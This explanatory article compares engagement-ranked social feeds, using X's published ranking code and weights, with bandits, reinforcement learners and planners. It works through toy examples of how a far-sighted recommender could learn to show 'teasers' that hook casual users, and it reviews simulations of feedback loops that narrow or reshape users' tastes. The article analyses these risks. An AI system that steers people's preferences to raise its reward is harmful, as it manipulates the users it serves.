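# Engagement-Optimising Recommender Systems and General Optimising Agents: What Each Can Do

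## How a feed is ranked and why its capability is disputed

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Shops use recommenders for products, and streaming services use them for films. Social media platforms use them to order the feed, the scrolling list of posts people see when they open the app. The large platforms mostly rank posts by expected engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Advertising pays for most of these platforms, and people who stay longer see more ads.

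A general agent, unlike a feed ranker, pursues goals over many steps in many kinds of environment, including ones its training never covered. Writers on AI safety often compare the two. Feed rankers already choose much of what billions of people read and watch, and engagement is not the same as what those people want, so some writers see the feed as an early case of powerful AI with the wrong objective. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a ranker can do, and so on how it works.

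X, formerly Twitter, has published unusually detailed information about how it ranks posts. In January 2026 it released code for its For You feed, the default in its app, and in August it added the numbers that set how much each kind of user action counts.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When a user opens the app, the phone sends a request to X's servers, where a component called Home Mixer runs the steps described in the repository's introductory file, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). Home Mixer first looks up whom the user follows and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared.

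Next it gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. Posts from accounts the user follows come from Thunder, a store that keeps everyone's recent posts in memory. Posts from everyone else come from a search across the whole platform. One neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into another list. The system multiplies the user's list by each post's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Posts with the highest totals become candidates. This method is coarse, but it takes little computation, which is necessary at this stage.

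Home Mixer then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted keywords.

The remaining posts go to the ranking model, Phoenix. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and X's engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released. It takes the user's engagement history and a candidate post, and outputs the probability that the user will take each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, clicking on it, following or muting its author, or reporting it. The introductory file lists fifteen such actions. The August code has about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of the repository. They include whether the user will copy the post's link and how many seconds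 the user will spend looking at it. X's engineers write that they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so whatever Phoenix uses to make these predictions, it learned from records of past engagement.

Phoenix scores each post on its own. The engineers blocked the connections through which one candidate could influence another's score, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. They say this keeps scores consistent and allows them to be cached. According to JOPR, X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and a user who refreshes within that time may get a feed from the same pool with no new predictions.

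A formula then combines each post's predictions into one score, and Home Mixer sorts the posts by score and keeps the top 50. A final round of checks removes deleted posts, spam, gore and similar content, with stricter rules for authors the user does not follow. The user gets 35 posts, and the other 15 are spares to replace any that these checks remove.

### The value model

The formula in the middle of all this is short:

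score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i on this post, and weightᵢ is a fixed number in a configuration file. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. This kind of formula is called a value model. The network learns from data what a user is likely to do, and the value model's weights set how much each action is worth to the platform.

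An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the second part. Post A is a holiday photo and post B is an angry political claim. The user is more likely to like A and more likely to reply to B. A like has weight 1, a report has weight −50, and a reply has a different weight in each of two cases.

| | Post A (holiday photo) | Post B (angry claim) |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
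| P(reply) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P(report) | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Score with reply weight 2 | 0.215 | 0.105 |
| Score with reply weight 10 | 0.295 | 0.425 |

With a reply weight of 2, post A (the photo) scores 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.215 and post B (the angry claim) scores 0.05 + 0.08 − 0.025 = 0.105, so the photo ranks first. Raising the reply weight to 10 increases B's reply term from 0.08 to 0.40, which puts the angry claim well ahead. The order flips once the reply weight passes about 5.7, even though the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

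### X's weights and how to read them

The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied the real weights out of the August code. These are the main ones:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
| Each second spent looking | 0.004 |
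| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

As JOPR explains, the weights in the table multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, and the formula doesn't count likes or reports that a post has already received. Plenty of people nevertheless read the table as an exchange rate. Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline of *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link is worth forty times as much as a like. Another claim that circulated was that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. According to a comment in the source file, the weights also make up for how rare an action is. Hardly anyone reports a post, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and needs a very large multiplier to affect the ranking. Part of the gap between 0.5 and −234 therefore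 reflects how rare reports are, and the table is only a rough guide to what X values.

On these weights the two invented posts come out close together, the photo at 0.127 and the angry claim at 0.108.

The sum is also not quite the final score. JOPR describes five adjustments that follow it:

- If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the code squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
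- One little-seen post from a small account can get a lift to around the fifteenth place. An optional version of this step uses a bandit, a learner that tries options and keeps track of which ones pay off, but X ships it switched off.
- An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
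- A final step trades some score for variety, so that near-identical posts do not fill the screen.

People wrote all five by hand, and the last three exist largely because only adding up engagement predictions can produce a feed that is repetitive or full of posts from strangers.

A recent change at X shows how a platform uses these numbers. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study that found the feed favours ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier wrote that the biggest cause was the reply predictor, because "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". X had therefore given replies what Bier called a "15x boost" on posts by friends. In the code, as JOPR reads it, the change adds 15 to the usual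 reply weight of 5, which quadruples it. The change covers only original posts where the author and the viewer follow each other.

If both invented posts come from mutual follows, the photo's score rises from 0.127 to 0.277 and the angry claim's from 0.108 to 0.708. The change favours conversation with friends over conversation with strangers, whether angry or not, so it reduces ragebait only to the extent that ragebait comes from strangers. Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise.

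Phoenix had been predicting replies, as its designers intended. Some of those replies were furious, and the formula counted them as much as any others until people at X noticed and changed a number in it.

### What X published and what it held back

Twitter had released part of its ranking code once before, in spring 2023, and that release did include weights. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75. Those weights, too, multiplied predictions. Negative feedback such as "not interested" already carried a high weight, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed because it let users teach the system what they did not want. The institute also observed that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already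 updated the file listing them once. Sol Messing, in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the code "highly redacted", and a critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

On 10 January 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, said that the new algorithm would be public within seven days and that updates would follow every four weeks. The first version came out on 20 January, as PPC Land (2026) reported. It included the architecture but omitted the weights "for security reasons", so readers could see that a block counted against a post but not by how much. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* listed the internal parameters of Phoenix among the other omissions. An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders can run.

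X released the weights on 13 August. TechCrunch reported that the new codebase was 10 to 15 times the size of the old one, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to roll out a tool that shows users whether labels limit the reach of their account or posts. In an announcement quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, the company said it aimed to let people judge for themselves "whether the system is fair".

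Outsiders still cannot judge the whole system, because "weights" can mean two things and X has published only one kind in full. The August numbers are the value model's weights, a few dozen figures that anyone can read. X has not released the other kind, the parameters of the Phoenix model that ranks the live feed. The model that outsiders can run has two layers and describes each item with 256 numbers. The live system, according to X's notes as quoted by onyxdigital, "uses a larger model with more layers and wider embeddings", but the notes do not give its size. Outsiders could therefore compute a post's score if they had the live model's predicted probabilities, but they have no way to get them.

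The training data is missing too, and the introductory file contains no results from live experiments, in which a platform gives different users different versions of the feed and compares what they do. Such results could settle Bier's claim about ragebait. Outsiders also have to take X's word that its servers run the published code.

The live model is the most important gap in assessing capability. A researcher told Engadget that decisions in these systems are moving into neural networks that even the companies' engineers do not fully understand. If a ranker has learned something about how to influence people, that knowledge would be in the network's parameters rather than in the value model, which is easy to inspect.

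### Reward, state and policy

Three terms from the theory of learning systems make the disagreement easier to state. A *reward* is the number that a system is trained to increase. For a feed ranker, that is roughly engagement, with each action weighted as in the value model. The *state* is everything about the user and the platform now that affects what happens next, including the user's interests and habits. The engagement history that Phoenix reads records only part of the state. A *policy* is a rule that determines what to show in each situation. X's whole pipeline, from the first lookup to the final 35 posts, amounts to a policy.

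X's formula scores a post on what the user is predicted to do with it now, and has no term for the user's state afterwards. The weight for following an author comes closest to an exception, because a follow changes which posts Thunder supplies from then on. But the formula simply adds four times the probability of a follow to the post's score, regardless of who the author is or what the user later reads.

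The state still changes. When someone replies to an angry post, that reply is in their history the next time Phoenix reads it, and they may also be a little angrier than before. Over months, the feed and the user's habits can shape each other substantially, whether or not any part of the system accounts for it.

People disagree about what the ranker in that loop can do. Some, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that feed rankers have learned to change people, because users with more predictable tastes bring in more engagement. Others reply that these systems only predict the next click and cannot choose a post for its effect on the user a month later.

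## Contextual bandits, long-horizon learners and planning agents

A recommender can choose a post for its effect on someone a month from now only if its objective includes outcomes that far ahead and it has some way to find out which posts lead to more engagement later. Supervised predictors and contextual bandits normally have neither, but reinforcement learners and planners have both. A reinforcement learner learns from experience which posts have this effect, and a planner works it out from predictions.

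### Predictors and bandits

A supervised engagement predictor learns from a log of past recommendations. Each entry records a context x (what the platform knew about the user and the moment), the item a it showed, and the reward r that followed, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The predictor uses these entries to estimate f(x, a), the average reward from showing item a in context x. The recommender then shows the item with the highest estimate. The pipeline published by X (formerly Twitter) works roughly this way, with the value model's weighted sum as the reward.

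The log contains no data on how users would have reacted to items they never saw. Suppose 6% of readers would click on a new article and 5% on an old one, and the platform tries the new article on 20 people. There is a 29% chance that none of them clicks. If none does, a predictor that averages past clicks estimates the new article's click rate at zero. The recommender then goes back to the old article and collects no further data that could correct the estimate.

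A contextual bandit deals with this by exploring, which means sometimes showing an item that doesn't look best to learn how good it is. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to spend money playing them to learn which one pays best. In each round the bandit observes a context, picks an item, receives a reward for that item alone, and updates its estimates.

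Bandits can explore in several ways. An ε-greedy bandit picks an item at random in a small fraction ε of rounds and picks the item with the highest estimate in the rest. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit adds a margin for uncertainty to each item's estimate and picks the item with the highest total. In a simple version, the margin is α/√n, where n is the number of times users have seen the item and α is an adjustable constant. With α = 0.5, an article with an estimated click rate of 6% after 10,000 showings scores 0.065. An article with an estimate of 4% after only 100 showings scores 0.09, so the bandit picks the second article and collects more data on it.

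In practice, predictors and bandits differ little. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reduces the bandit problem to predicting rewards, and notes that most applications "take the bandit nature completely for granted" and don't use the name.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a contextual bandit as a problem in which the next context depends on neither the previous context nor the action. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a looser definition, in which contexts can arrive in any order and the bandit takes the sequence as given. Under either definition, the algorithm does not try to influence which contexts come next.

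### Regret

Researchers judge a bandit by its regret, the total reward it missed by not picking the best item every time:

regret = Σₜ [ f(xₜ, a*ₜ) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ]

Here f is the true average reward, aₜ is the item the bandit picked in round t, and a*ₜ is the best item for that round's context. If the best article for a reader has a 6% click rate and the bandit shows one with 5%, the round adds 0.01 to the regret.

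*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves an upper limit on expected regret when a separate UCB bandit runs for each context. With A items, K possible contexts and T rounds, the regret stays within a constant multiple of √(AKT log(eAKT)). This limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many rounds cut the limit on average regret to a tenth. An ε-greedy bandit with a fixed ε can't match this, because it keeps picking at random in the same share of rounds long after it has found the best item.

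Both terms in the formula use the same context xₜ, so regret compares the bandit's choices with the best possible choices for the users who arrived, in the condition in which they arrived. Different earlier recommendations might have made users more or less engaged, but regret doesn't measure that effect. The theorem still holds when recommendations change people, because it applies to any sequence of contexts, including one that depends on the bandit's own choices.

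### Choosing the lead story at Yahoo

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) ran an early and much-cited test of contextual bandits in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. They wanted to pick the lead story on Yahoo's front page for each visitor from a small pool of articles that human editors refreshed hourly. A click on the lead story earned a reward of 1.

Their algorithm, LinUCB, is a UCB bandit that uses what it learns from one user to make predictions about similar ones. It describes each user by a list of numbers x, and assumes that an article's click rate is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights θₐ that it estimates for each article a. It then picks the article with the highest value of

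x·θₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

The first term is the estimated click rate, and the second is the margin for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ summarises the users who have already seen article a, and the margin is wide when few of them resembled the current user.

The team started with more than a thousand facts about each user: gender, age band, location, and about 1,000 categories summarising the user's activity on Yahoo's sites. They reduced these to six numbers, five measuring how closely the user matched each of five groups and one constant.

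A bandit is hard to test on old data because the log records only how a visitor reacted to the article shown, and the bandit might have picked a different one. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using traffic for which Yahoo had chosen the articles at random. They ran the algorithm on one visit at a time. If it picked the article the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and recorded whether there was a click. Otherwise they discarded the visit. With K articles in the pool, this keeps about one visit in K, and because Yahoo's original choice was random, the kept visits are a fair sample of what would have happened live. The team tuned the algorithms on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009 and tested them on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May.

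The results below are click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice. They cover only traffic where the system uses its current estimates and doesn't explore. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no user information | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no user information | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with user information | 1.769 | 1.262 |
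| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, also sharing data between articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

In the paper's headline result, LinUCB beat plain ε-greedy by 12.5%. Most of that gain came from using information about the user, because ε-greedy with the same information beat plain ε-greedy by 10.8%. Better exploration made a bigger difference when data was scarce. With 1% of the data, UCB beat plain ε-greedy by 9.7% without any user information, and the version of LinUCB that shared data between articles beat plain ε-greedy by 20.1%.

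The replay method is reliable only if visits are independent of one another. Yahoo also assigned visits rather than people to the random traffic group, so a reader who refreshed the page could drop out of the group. The experiment therefore measured clicks one visit at a time and could not have detected any effect of one day's lead story on the same reader the next day. Li and colleagues noted that users' interests change over time but left the matter for future work.

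### Markov decision processes

Ten years later, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, objected to exactly this treatment of visits. Most recommenders, they wrote, use supervised learning or contextual bandits, which treat every visit as a new person drawn from the population, even when the same person comes back every day. They modelled the whole series of a user's visits as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of:

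- a set of states s, here descriptions of the user at each visit;
- a set of actions a, here the possible recommendations;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a discount factor γ, from 0 to 1;
- probabilities for the state in which a user starts.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything from the past that still matters has to be part of the current state.

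The goal is a policy that maximises the expected value of the return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten visits from now counts about 35% as much as the same reward today. With γ = 0, only r₁ counts, and the system is myopic. For γ below 1, a reward of r on every visit forever adds up to r/(1 − γ), so a reward of 1 per visit totals 10 when γ is 0.9.

A contextual bandit is the special case in which actions don't affect the next state. Looking ahead is then pointless, because choosing the action with the best immediate reward each time also gives the best total, whatever the discount factor γ is. A reinforcement learner handles the general case, starting without knowledge of the transitions or rewards and learning a policy from what followed each action.

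Which recommender looks better depends on whether clicks are counted per visit or per person. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a car maker's website. One strategy offers every visitor a discount straight away, and visitors either take it or leave. Another first shows them an attractive finance offer and a good service deal, and saves the discount for a later visit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the immediate discount gets 8 clicks from 100 people who visit once each, and the slower campaign gets 15 clicks from 100 people who visit three times each. The slower campaign gets nearly twice as many clicks per person, but a system that maximises clicks per visit would choose the immediate discount, because it gets clicks on 8% of visits rather than 5%.

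A recommender that serves the company well over the long run may serve the user less well. *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (2017) lists, under the heading "Self preservation", items that short-sighted recommenders handle badly, including ads that send the user to another site, games that keep the user busy without bringing in revenue, and films that inspire the user to take up sport. A recommender that maximised each user's lifetime value to the company could learn to hold back such a film, however much people enjoyed it.

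### A casual or hooked user

A small invented example shows the difference between a bandit and a long-horizon system. A user is either casual or hooked. The platform can show either a useful item or a teaser, which is a post that advertises something but leaves it out until next time. The reward is engagement.

| User now | Item | Reward | User at next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Useful | 0.5 | Casual |
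| Casual | Teaser | 0.3 | Hooked |
| Hooked | Useful | 0.4 | Casual |
| Hooked | Teaser | 0.8 | Hooked |

Take a bandit that has learned all four rewards, has stopped exploring, and can observe whether the user is casual or hooked. For a casual user it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows the useful item. The user stays casual, so the bandit makes the same comparison at the next visit and shows useful items for ever. It would show teasers to a user who was already hooked, but it never shows one to get someone hooked. (If it were still exploring, it would sooner or later show a casual user a teaser by chance and then carry on with teasers, since those pay best with a hooked user.)

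Now take a planner that knows the whole table. With a hooked user it always shows the teaser, because 0.8 is the highest reward available and the user stays hooked. The only real decision is what to show a casual user. Useful items for ever are worth

0.5 / (1 − γ)

Teasers from now on bring 0.3 once and then 0.8 at every later visit, which is worth

0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ)

The teaser is better when the second expression is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives

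0.3(1 − γ) + 0.8γ > 0.5
0.3 + 0.5γ > 0.5
γ > 0.4

The first teaser loses 0.2 today but adds 0.3 at every later visit. The later gains outweigh the loss when γ is above 0.4.

| γ | Useful items for ever | Teasers from now on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

At the threshold of 0.4, a reward two visits away counts for only 0.16 of a reward today, so in this example hooking the user becomes worthwhile even for a system with very little foresight.

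The example also shows that a policy can be better by the bandit's own measure, regret, and still earn less reward in the long run. Over 100 visits the bandit earns 50 with a regret of zero, because it makes the best choice for a casual user every time. Showing teasers from the start earns 79.5 with a regret of 0.2, all from the first visit.

Planning ahead can also benefit the user. Suppose hooked users grow tired of teasers, and the reward for showing them one falls from 0.8 to 0.45. That is still more than the 0.4 for a useful item, so a bandit keeps showing them teasers. A planner with γ above 0.5 instead shows a useful item and accepts 0.4 once, because the user then becomes casual again and useful items earn 0.5 a visit from then on. Under the original rewards the planner hooked a casual user, so whether planning hooks users or frees them depends on the rewards and transitions.

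### Long-run policies that never look ahead

A long-horizon recommender can pick an item without any such calculation if it has learned the action value of each combination of state and item. The action value is the total discounted reward from showing that item now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Here are the action values for the original example at γ = 0.9, next to the numbers a bandit would learn.

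| User and item | Bandit's estimate | Action value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Casual, useful | 0.5 | 7.25 |
| Casual, teaser | 0.3 | 7.50 |
| Hooked, useful | 0.4 | 7.15 |
| Hooked, teaser | 0.8 | 8.00 |

The first action value is for showing one useful item now and teasers after that, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.25. Showing useful items forever would give 5.0.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds these numbers by trial and error. After each visit, it moves its estimate for the item just shown a little towards r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state). At first the estimates reflect mostly immediate rewards. After many visits, the high value of having a hooked user raises the estimate for the teaser that hooked them. The algorithm learns this from the higher rewards that tend to follow the teaser, without having to predict that the teaser will hook anyone.

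When a casual user arrives, the bandit compares 0.5 with 0.3 and the long-horizon recommender compares 7.25 with 7.50. Both choose the option with the larger number, but they were trained to estimate different things. Theocharous and colleagues built their short-sighted and long-horizon ad recommenders from the same kind of model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the short-sighted one to predict the immediate click and the long-horizon one to predict the click plus the estimated value of later visits. Code that scores every item and picks the highest could therefore belong to either kind of system, and telling them apart requires knowing what the scores estimate. X's published formula scores only immediate actions, so it is short-sighted in form.

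A planner does look ahead. It has a model of its environment, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, and it uses the model to compare sequences of actions before choosing one. For a casual user and two visits, there are four sequences to compare. At γ = 0.9 their values are:

- useful, then useful: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95
- useful, then teaser: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.77
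- teaser, then useful: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66
- teaser, then teaser: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02

So looking two visits ahead is enough for the planner to choose the teaser at this γ. The threshold for γ is 2/3 at that depth and falls towards 0.4 as the planner looks further ahead.

The computation needed to search ahead grows rapidly with each added visit. Choosing one post per visit from 1,000 candidates gives 10¹⁵ possible sequences over five visits, far too many to check while someone waits for an app to open. A recommender could still plan over a few broad options, such as topics, or plan in advance and store the result.

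In return, planning lets a system adapt faster. If the reward for showing a hooked user a teaser drops to 0.45, a planner given the corrected number stops showing teasers at the next visit. A Q-learning system keeps showing them until it has collected enough new experience to revise its estimates. Fast adaptation matters even more for general agents, which have to act in environments where they have little or no experience.

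| System | Explores on purpose | Counts later rewards | Predicts consequences when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised predictor | No | No | No |
| Contextual bandit | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Reinforcement learner | Usually | Yes, if γ is above 0 | Not necessarily |
| Planner | Not necessarily | Yes, as far as it looks ahead | Yes |

### What "stateless" means

Feed rankers have plenty of memory. People who say these systems can't plan often call them stateless, which is easy to misread as meaning that they have none. Phoenix, for example, reads a user's engagement history. The contexts in Li and colleagues' experiment summarised what people had done across Yahoo, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a person's interaction history as the typical context for a bandit on the internet.

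A ranker is stateless here if it ignores how its action changes the next situation. The bandit in the example can observe whether the user is hooked and choose items accordingly, but it attaches no value to the user becoming hooked. With a longer history, the bandit could estimate the user's current condition more precisely, but it still wouldn't count what happens next. The planner needs to know only whether the user is casual or hooked to work out that hooking them would increase its long-term reward.

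A long history is useful to any of these systems because no platform can observe a person's moods and habits directly. In a partially observable MDP, where part of the state is hidden, the best choice can depend on everything the system has observed so far. The length of the history a ranker uses is therefore poor evidence either way about whether it can steer people.

### What a bandit cannot do by design

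A bandit can give up reward now for more later by exploring. As Li and colleagues explain, it accepts fewer clicks in the short term so that its later picks are better. But it can't give up reward in order to change the user. Once it has good estimates of the four rewards in the example, nothing in its objective favours showing a casual user a teaser.

Even this depends on what the designers count as the reward. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a shift towards judging recommendations over longer periods, and cites work on podcasts that measured engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. A reward that covers 60 days includes some of an item's effects on the user. Suppose the reward in the example is total engagement over ten visits, without discounting, and the bandit that showed useful items for ever chooses the items for the last nine. Showing a useful item first leads to ten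 rewards of 0.5, or 5.0 in total. Showing a teaser first hooks the user, so the old bandit follows with more teasers, and the total is 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. A new bandit trained on these totals would choose the teaser.

The new bandit would still judge one recommendation at a time, taking the rest of the system's later behaviour as given. If the platform had a fixed rule of showing useful items at all nine later visits, a teaser now would lead to a total of 0.3 + 0.4 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.7. That is less than 5.0, so the bandit would learn to avoid the teaser. To discover that a teaser leads to a higher total if more teasers follow, a system has to evaluate the choices together, as a reinforcement learner or a planner does. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly states that bandits explore intelligently, which helps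 to correct the biases in a recommender's own data, but that they leave out the downstream effects of recommendations.

A bandit with an immediate reward also does not explore to learn how its choices affect a user's future behaviour. Suppose a platform has shown teasers to a million casual users. It has a very accurate estimate that teasers earn 0.3, but no record of what those users did next. A UCB bandit's margin for uncertainty about teasers is now almost zero, so it stops showing them. For a system with γ = 0.9, testing whether teasers hook people would be well worthwhile. Each further trial loses 0.2 in engagement, but if teasers do hook people, switching to them gains 2.5 for every casual user. The bandit does not run these trials because the results would not change its estimate of any immediate reward.

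## Long-run effects from a ranker with no foresight

A myopic ranker can get casual users hooked, even though it isn't optimised to show them teasers for that purpose. Sometimes the post that earns the most engagement now also happens to change the user. Creators may learn what the ranker favours and post more of it. The company may also test several versions of the ranker and keep the one that hooks the most people.

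### Drift

In the example of casual and hooked users, a teaser earned 0.3 with a casual user and a useful item earned 0.5, so the bandit kept showing useful items forever. Now suppose the teaser is catchier and earns 0.6 the first time, and nothing else changes.

The bandit compares rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and shows the teaser, which has the higher one. At the next visit the user is hooked, so the rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, and the bandit shows another teaser. A planner makes the same choices at every value of γ, because the teaser now gives a higher reward both immediately and later. Someone who saw only the two feeds couldn't tell which system was planning.

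The bandit and the planner behave differently when the item that does best today lowers engagement later. Suppose the catchy teaser leaves users weary instead of hooked, and weary users give only 0.3 for anything they see from then on. The bandit still shows the teaser for its immediate 0.6. At γ = 0.9, that choice is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3 in total, while showing useful items forever is worth 5. A planner with γ above 1/3 would stick to useful items. So a bandit can change users in ways that hurt the platform too.

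Even with the original rewards, a bandit can end up hooking people if it cannot observe who is hooked. Suppose it starts by showing teasers and useful items at random with equal probability. Half of all visits then come from people hooked by a teaser on their previous visit. Averaged over everyone, teasers earn (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55 and useful items earn (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. A bandit that chooses by these averages then shows everyone teasers. Soon all its users are hooked, teasers earn 0.8, and the new data seem to confirm the choice. Real rankers fall between a bandit that can observe who is hooked and one that cannot, because a user's history reveals only part of their state.

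Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a loop of this kind with 100 items. The simulated user saw five items at a time and was more likely to click on the ones that interested them. Clicking on an item raised their interest in it a little, and ignoring it lowered their interest by the same amount. The size of the change varied from item to item, and for some items clicking lowered interest and ignoring raised it. The team compared five recommenders over 5,000 rounds and measured how fast the user's interests moved away from where they started.

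| Recommender | How it picks items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Knows which items gain most from each click, and shows those | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Knows what the user likes most now, and shows that | Second |
| Thompson sampling | A bandit that draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the highest | Third |
| UCB | A bandit that adds a margin for uncertainty | Fourth |
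| Random | Shows any five items | Slowest |

Under every recommender except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The far-sighted system in this comparison is the optimal oracle, which maximises clicks over the long run. In this model, then, foresight sped up a drift that the myopic recommenders also caused.

Exploration did not reliably slow the drift. Adding a little random noise to the oracle's choices sped it up, because the user was shown items that drew them more strongly than their initial favourites. Adding more noise slowed it down again. A steady supply of new items worked better. UCB has to try every new item before it returns to old ones, and its drift nearly stopped even when new items arrived at a falling rate. Thompson sampling needed a constant rate to achieve this. Both oracles kept drifting even with new items.

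Feeds get new posts every second, but this may not protect their users, because the "items" in the model can also be categories, and new topics appear far more slowly than new posts. For example, someone could see angry posts every day without ever seeing the same post twice.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, worked out where such a loop ends up. Their contextual bandit assumes that each user's tastes are fixed, while in fact every recommendation pulls them towards the item shown:

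new taste = old taste + β × (item shown − old taste)

Tastes and items are both lists of numbers. With β = 0.1, a user's tastes move a tenth of the way towards the recommended item, and β shrinks over time as people's tastes become more fixed. A second number, a, sets how strongly the bandit favours items with higher estimated rewards. An item whose estimated reward is 0.1 higher than another's appears e^(0.1a) times as often, or about twice as often when a is 7.

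Below a critical value of a, users end up with the same tastes wherever they started. Above it there are several possible end points, and a user's starting tastes help determine which one they reach. In one example with three items, raising a from 7 to 8 changed the outcome from one end point to several. In both cases, the bandit's estimates converge on the user's actual tastes. A bandit that has reshaped someone's tastes therefore ends up predicting them very well, and we can't tell from its accuracy that it changed them.

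All these models assume that people come to like what they see. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) instead simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared the overlap between similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommender only once, users' choices became slightly too alike, but this effect faded. When they retrained it at every step on data that its own recommendations had shaped, the excess overlap kept growing with no benefit to users. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of similar users.

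This makes real-world data hard to interpret. If people's choices in a platform's logs narrow over the years, their tastes may have changed, or the ranker may have offered them a narrower range of items.

A myopic system can also influence people very effectively if it is rewarded for doing so. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) designed a bandit to increase the share of people who prefer option 1 to option 2. In their model, each person who likes the option they are shown adds a supporter to it, and each person who dislikes it adds a supporter to the other option. They proved that showing whichever option gains the most supporters for option 1 right now is also the best policy in the long run.

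That policy doesn't always show people option 1. Suppose fans of option 2 have a 30% chance of liking option 1 and a 50% chance of liking option 2. Showing them option 1 gains it a supporter 30% of the time, while showing them option 2 disappoints them, and so gains option 1 a supporter, 50% of the time. Feed rankers earn reward for engagement, not for changing minds, but a company that rewarded its ranker for changing minds might not need one that plans ahead.

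### Users who push back

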